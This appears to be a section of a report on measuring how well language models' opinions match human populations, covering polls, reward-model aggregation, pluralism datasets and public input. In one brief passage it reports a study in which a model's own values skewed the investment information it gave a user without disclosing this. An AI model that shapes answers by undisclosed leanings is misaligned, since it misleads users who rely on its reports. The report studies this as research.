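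Most measures look at one question at a time, so they can miss unrealistic combinations of answers. Suppose half of a population supports both lower taxes and lower public spending, and the other half opposes both. A model that answers each question by tossing a coin matches the 50% support for each policy. But half of its simulated respondents support one policy and oppose the other, a combination that nobody in the population holds. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduced self-correlation distance, which measures whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as people's.

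### Opinion polls as a test

In 2023 two studies made alignment claims testable by giving models the questions that pollsters ask people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls of Americans by the Pew Research Center. They read the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to each answer, and compared them with the answers of the US population and of 60 groups within it. For a question with N answers on a scale,

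alignment = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. On most topics, the models agreed with the US population about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to make the match worse:

| Group | davinci (before human feedback) | text-davinci-003 (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.77 | 0.66 |
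| Moderate | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Liberal | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The later model resembled all three groups less, and the very conservative group least. It gave more than 99% of its probability to approving of Joe Biden, the most popular answer on one side, so its answers no longer reflected the disagreement among people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly.

A high score on this measure isn't always a sign of understanding. Suppose people split 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% over four answers on a scale. A model that gives each answer 25%, whatever the question, scores 0.90, while a model that always gives one of the two most popular answers scores 0.77. Some of the earlier models' advantage may therefore have come from spreading probability across the answers. Santurkar and colleagues describe their test as a probe and warn developers against optimising for it, since a perfect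 match with some groups would mean matching racist views.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

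The people who rated this model's helpfulness were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, but the model didn't reproduce the spread of American opinion. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans chose that answer. Recruiting representative raters doesn't guarantee representative answers, partly because the raters were judging how helpful a reply was rather than giving their own opinions on the economy.

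Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer made its answers more similar to Russians' answers than to those of people in other countries. But on whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, it gave 74% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", compared with about 31% and 42% among Russians. A company could truthfully report that the prompt improved the match with Russia even if a Russian user found the model's answers a caricature.

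In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) compared several models before and after alignment training. On the global questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality test GPT-3 moved closer to people. The distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was 0.26, so even before alignment training the models were further from Americans than Japanese people were.

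### Newer polls of newer models

The models in those studies are now obsolete, but tests of their successors have found similar gaps. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared 150,000 model queries with World Values Survey data and concluded that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) reports that The Economist put questions from the same survey to 25 leading models in 2026, and that most fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map of human values, far from most countries' populations.

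A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. If so, a government can't assume that a model built in its country shares its citizens' views.

The methods have improved too. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which tests models against public opinion in Asia, uses the surveys' demographic weights to make the human answers more representative. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that models predict US polls better when researchers ask for the whole distribution of answers than when they ask the model to answer as one person. This agrees with the earlier evidence on asking for percentages. The 2023 tests, which read the probabilities of a single answer, therefore probably understated how well the models could predict public disagreement,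 and they are better evidence of a model's default answers.

### How preference training merges disagreement

Part of the loss of disagreement comes from the reward model, which gives each response a single score fitted to many people's choices. The usual training data doesn't identify who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that when it is present, a reward model trained by standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, provided that raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random and there is enough data. The Borda count is an old voting rule that here scores each response by how often people prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

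Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most people rank A first, and so prefer it to B. B still gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to C. The Bradley–Terry formula from the start of the report fits these data best with scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. With these scores, the reward model would predict that 63% of raters prefer B to A, although only 45% do.

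B may well be the better choice. No rater ranked it last, while 45% ranked A last, and many people would accept B as a compromise. But the company couldn't honestly say that its model gives the answer most people prefer. The result also depends on which responses the raters saw. If the company had not shown them C, A would have won 55% to 45%.

Raters can exploit this rule. If the 55% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Ordinary online workers probably don't bother, but an organised group with strong views on abortion or immigration might.

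Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information takes one point of benefit from each of the 80% who are well off and gives ten points to each of the other 20%. The average benefit rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student, but 80% of raters choose the reply without the information, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

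Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. When they combined ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness and hid which was which, the share of variation that one version of the model could explain from the text fell to 0.53, from 0.89 and 0.77 for the two sets separately. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters were applying different standards, but would still have to decide whose standard to follow.

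### Datasets that keep the people visible

To make that choice openly, a developer needs to know who the raters were. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and the US. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects. They scored the replies of up to four models to each opening message. Every score links to an anonymous profile of the participant's background and stated preferences.

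Changing the sample changed which models ranked highest. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people often produced different rankings.

In a simulation, panels of Americans each picked a model for everyone else. Small panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Panels of 100 white people led to higher average satisfaction across the whole population than representative panels of 100, but did worse for non-white people, so a company that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels.

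Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four models. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single model can be expected to satisfy everyone. But 45% is a high share with four options, and the same model could have beaten each of the others in a two-way vote. The figure is also based on replies of about 50 words or fewer that older models gave to English-speaking online workers.

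The participants disagreed about how important it is for a model to share their values. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were widely spread and averaged 54, while the average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89.

Profiling each rater can't make up for giving them a poor set of responses to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, participants chose between responses written to express different values. They differed widely within every country on both axes of the values map described earlier. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side.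 The researchers report that these answers align with only 41% of people's preferences.

The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models, not the share who were satisfied. Each person made only about 14 choices on the two axes combined, so even people with identical tastes would have scattered somewhat by chance. The models' averages used more prompts, which makes the models look more alike than people. Neither point explains why all 21 models leaned the same way.

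This leaning limits what a model can learn from raters' choices. When a model wrote four responses to a request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. In the other sets, raters who wanted such a response could not choose one. Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so other researchers can study the disagreement directly.

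The position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2026) argues that datasets should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even when it doesn't help accuracy, because it reflects the plurality of human values. It cites a study of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

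Variation doesn't always seem valuable in itself. If a public debate persuaded most people to give up a prejudice, their answers would vary less, and that would be no loss. The paper's practical proposals don't depend on variation always being valuable. Developers could publish each rater's answers and describe how they recruited the raters, which major developers have almost stopped doing since 2022. When a system has to give one answer, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling by majority vote and record dissents.

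### Three aims that can conflict

Developers who accept that people disagree still have to decide what a model should do about it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully answers from a particular perspective, such as that of a religion or a political group, when asked to.
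- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

A model can achieve one of these and fail the others. Suppose 60% of a country's adults oppose lowering the voting age to 16, 30% support it, and 10% would lower it only for local elections.

| What the model does | Presents all three views? | Takes a requested view? | Matches the population? |
|---|---|---|---|
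| Always explains all three views, whatever the request | Yes | No | No |
| Gives one view at random in the ratio 60:30:10, whatever the request | No | No | Yes |
| Supports a lower voting age unless asked to argue for another view | No | Yes | No |

The second model would do well in an opinion-poll test but would make a strange adviser, since each user would hear one randomly chosen view. It would be useful to a researcher testing a survey before paying for real respondents. A student preparing for a debate needs the third model, and the first is better for an undecided voter.

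Presenting every reasonable answer requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they let developers add safety limits. A low threshold could give a fringe theory the same space as a well-supported one, and a high one could exclude a small minority's view of its own treatment. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would at least let readers see the differences in support.

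*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the view that ordinary alignment training suits this first aim, because long chatbot answers usually include a few perspectives. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two direct tests of such answers. OvertonBench uses human judgments to measure how many viewpoints a model's answers represent, and PluralEval compares answers with groups of opinions from real online discussions.

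There is still little evidence on whether models cover the views of particular groups. Among the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only four met their criteria for testing whether a model covers people's views, and all four used a general population. None tested whether a model covers the range of views within a country or a minority. They would not support a developer's claim, for example, that a chatbot represents "all Muslim perspectives" on a question.

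### When people's views are unjust

Even a perfect match with a clearly defined population wouldn't show that a model is good. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife. In Tajikistan only 23% did, and most people chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model that matched opinion in Tajikistan would therefore usually say that wife-beating is sometimes justified. A developer who called that model aligned and meant it as approval would also have to assume that models ought to say what the people around them think.

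Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models less aligned with WEIRD values more often give answers that violate human rights. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models and had three language models judge whether each answer violated an article of a human rights charter. On a sample of 150 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched a human assessment 91% of the time. The models are listed below from most to least aligned with WEIRD countries, based roughly on the paper's five measures.

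| Model | Universal Declaration | Asia (ASEAN) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Their figures support this only in part. Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration, and GPT-3.5 had the most violations of all under the Asian charter. BLOOM is also an older and weaker model than GPT-4, which could explain some of its bad answers, such as agreeing that a man who can't father children "is not a real man". Five models are too few to separate the effect of being less WEIRD from the effect of being less capable. The Tajik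 survey result supports the moral point without relying on the models, because it comes from people.

A common reply is to set a minimum standard first, such as ruling out answers that violate basic rights, and match people only within it. This would exclude answers that condone wife-beating, but somebody has to choose the standard, and the choice can change how a model ranks. In the table, GPT-3.5 had the second-fewest violations under the Universal Declaration and the most under the Asian charter. Human judges also disagreed about what counts as a violation, for example whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours is one or is a personal preference.

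A moral realist would add that the charters could be wrong, and a relativist would add that each community's standards should decide. Neither would accept a high survey match as enough to show that a model is aligned with people.

Some proposals still treat a match with people's answers as the target. Springer Nature Communities' *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* suggests that regulators could monitor AI systems by comparing their answers with national survey results. That could alert a regulator to a model that promotes foreign political views. But a regulator that penalised every difference would also penalise a model for rejecting a prejudice that most of the country held.

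### Answers to a poll and behaviour in use

People usually ask chatbots for help with things like a letter, a diagnosis or a quarrel, and a model's poll answers may be a poor guide to how it handles these requests. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Gu and colleagues, who found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal.

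*Value Leakage* (2026) describes how a model's values can affect its practical answers without the user knowing. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude's values influenced the information it gave, and it mostly failed to disclose this. Across the tests, models favoured morally good outcomes, their own developers, and some human leisure activities over others. A poll about honesty or business ethics would probably not reveal any of this.

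In July 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's values across models and languages*, a study of the values that its models express in real use. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages, in which users had given Claude a subjective task. A Claude model marked which of 339 values appeared in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

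Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, for example by affirming the user's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, for example by challenging assumptions and asking for evidence. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of the plan's quality. An ordinary values survey wouldn't detect this, because its questions cover subjects like God and immigration, not how bluntly to criticise a plan.

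The differences between the three models were small compared with those between individual conversations. The study's four axes captured only about 15% of the variation in values, and The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, produced the labels. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that the values Claude expresses vary with context, so a short profile of a model's values leaves out much.

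The study has no human reference, so it can't show whether Claude is aligned with Hindi speakers or Russian speakers. Hindi speakers may want warm feedback, or they may be getting worse advice. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable. To find out, researchers would need to ask those users, preferably while showing them both versions of the reply.

The study also didn't give the same models a poll, so it doesn't directly test whether poll answers predict behaviour. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) used a design that could help, putting 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet both as survey questions and as requests for advice. For instance, if a model's survey answer favours independence in children, the request for advice can show whether its advice to a worried parent does too.

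Polls are still useful as a quick way to find warning signs. If a model's questionnaire answers condone wife-beating, its developer has good reason to check its responses to users about domestic violence. A reassuring answer is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently when nobody is asking about its principles.

### Asking the public what a model should do

Some people defend public input on grounds of authority, without claiming that the public is always right. A chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about euthanasia, and a few employees of a private company have no obvious right to choose that response for everyone. A fair process could make the resulting rules legitimate even for people who disagree with them, as an election can.

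Anthropic and OpenAI have surveyed the public about the values their models should have, and CivAI's *AI Opinions* notes that people disagreed significantly on many important questions. Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 survey about its rules for model behaviour had about 1,000 participants from several countries.

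The argument from authority depends on the sample. An election gives a government authority over the people who could vote in it, so a sample of 1,000 Americans has a weak claim to set rules for users in India or Brazil. A sample spread over many countries includes more of the people affected, but may have only a few dozen from each. Even within one country, small groups are hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates the whole population's view to within about 3 percentage points, but it would include only about 20 members of a minority that makes up 2% of the country, and the margin of error for that minority's view would be up to 22 points.

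The rule for combining the answers matters as much as the sample. If a principle needs a majority, a large group can impose it on a small one. If it needs support from every major group, contested principles are excluded, and the company must decide the hardest questions itself. Kirk and colleagues also point out that groups who deliberate may reach different conclusions from people who answer individually, as participants did in PRISM.

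Finally, the company has to act on what it hears. Kirk and colleagues write that participation requires "being asked and being heard". A company that runs a public exercise and then trains its main product on other rules has learned something about public opinion, but it can't use the exercise to justify the product. The company should report who took part, who wrote the options, how it combined the votes, which results it rejected, and which of its models follow the results it accepted.

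### Rewriting a broad claim

Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot "is aligned with human values", and publishes this evidence:

| Detail | What the company tested |
|---|---|
| People | A representative sample of 1,200 US adults in October 2026 |
| Questions | 200 yes-or-no questions about public policy |
| Measure | Average gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes" answers: 6 percentage points overall, 11 for adults over 65 |
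| Setting | A prompt in English that asked for a percentage |

The claim has to refer to "US adults" rather than "humans", because nobody else took part, and to "answers to 200 policy questions" rather than "values", because the questions leave out friendship, religion and most of what people ask chatbots about. The 6-point gap is good but could be smaller, since two random samples of 1,200 people would typically differ by about 1.5 points.

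"Aligned" has to go as well. The chatbot predicted what people would say, which doesn't show that it gives advice in keeping with their views, that they approve of its behaviour or that their views are just. The company could test the first two by having a similar sample judge the chatbot's replies to real requests. For the third it would need a moral argument. Until then, its evidence supports this claim:

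"In October 2026, when we asked our chatbot in English to predict how US adults would answer 200 yes-or-no questions about public policy, its estimates were off by 6 percentage points on average, and by 11 points for adults over 65."
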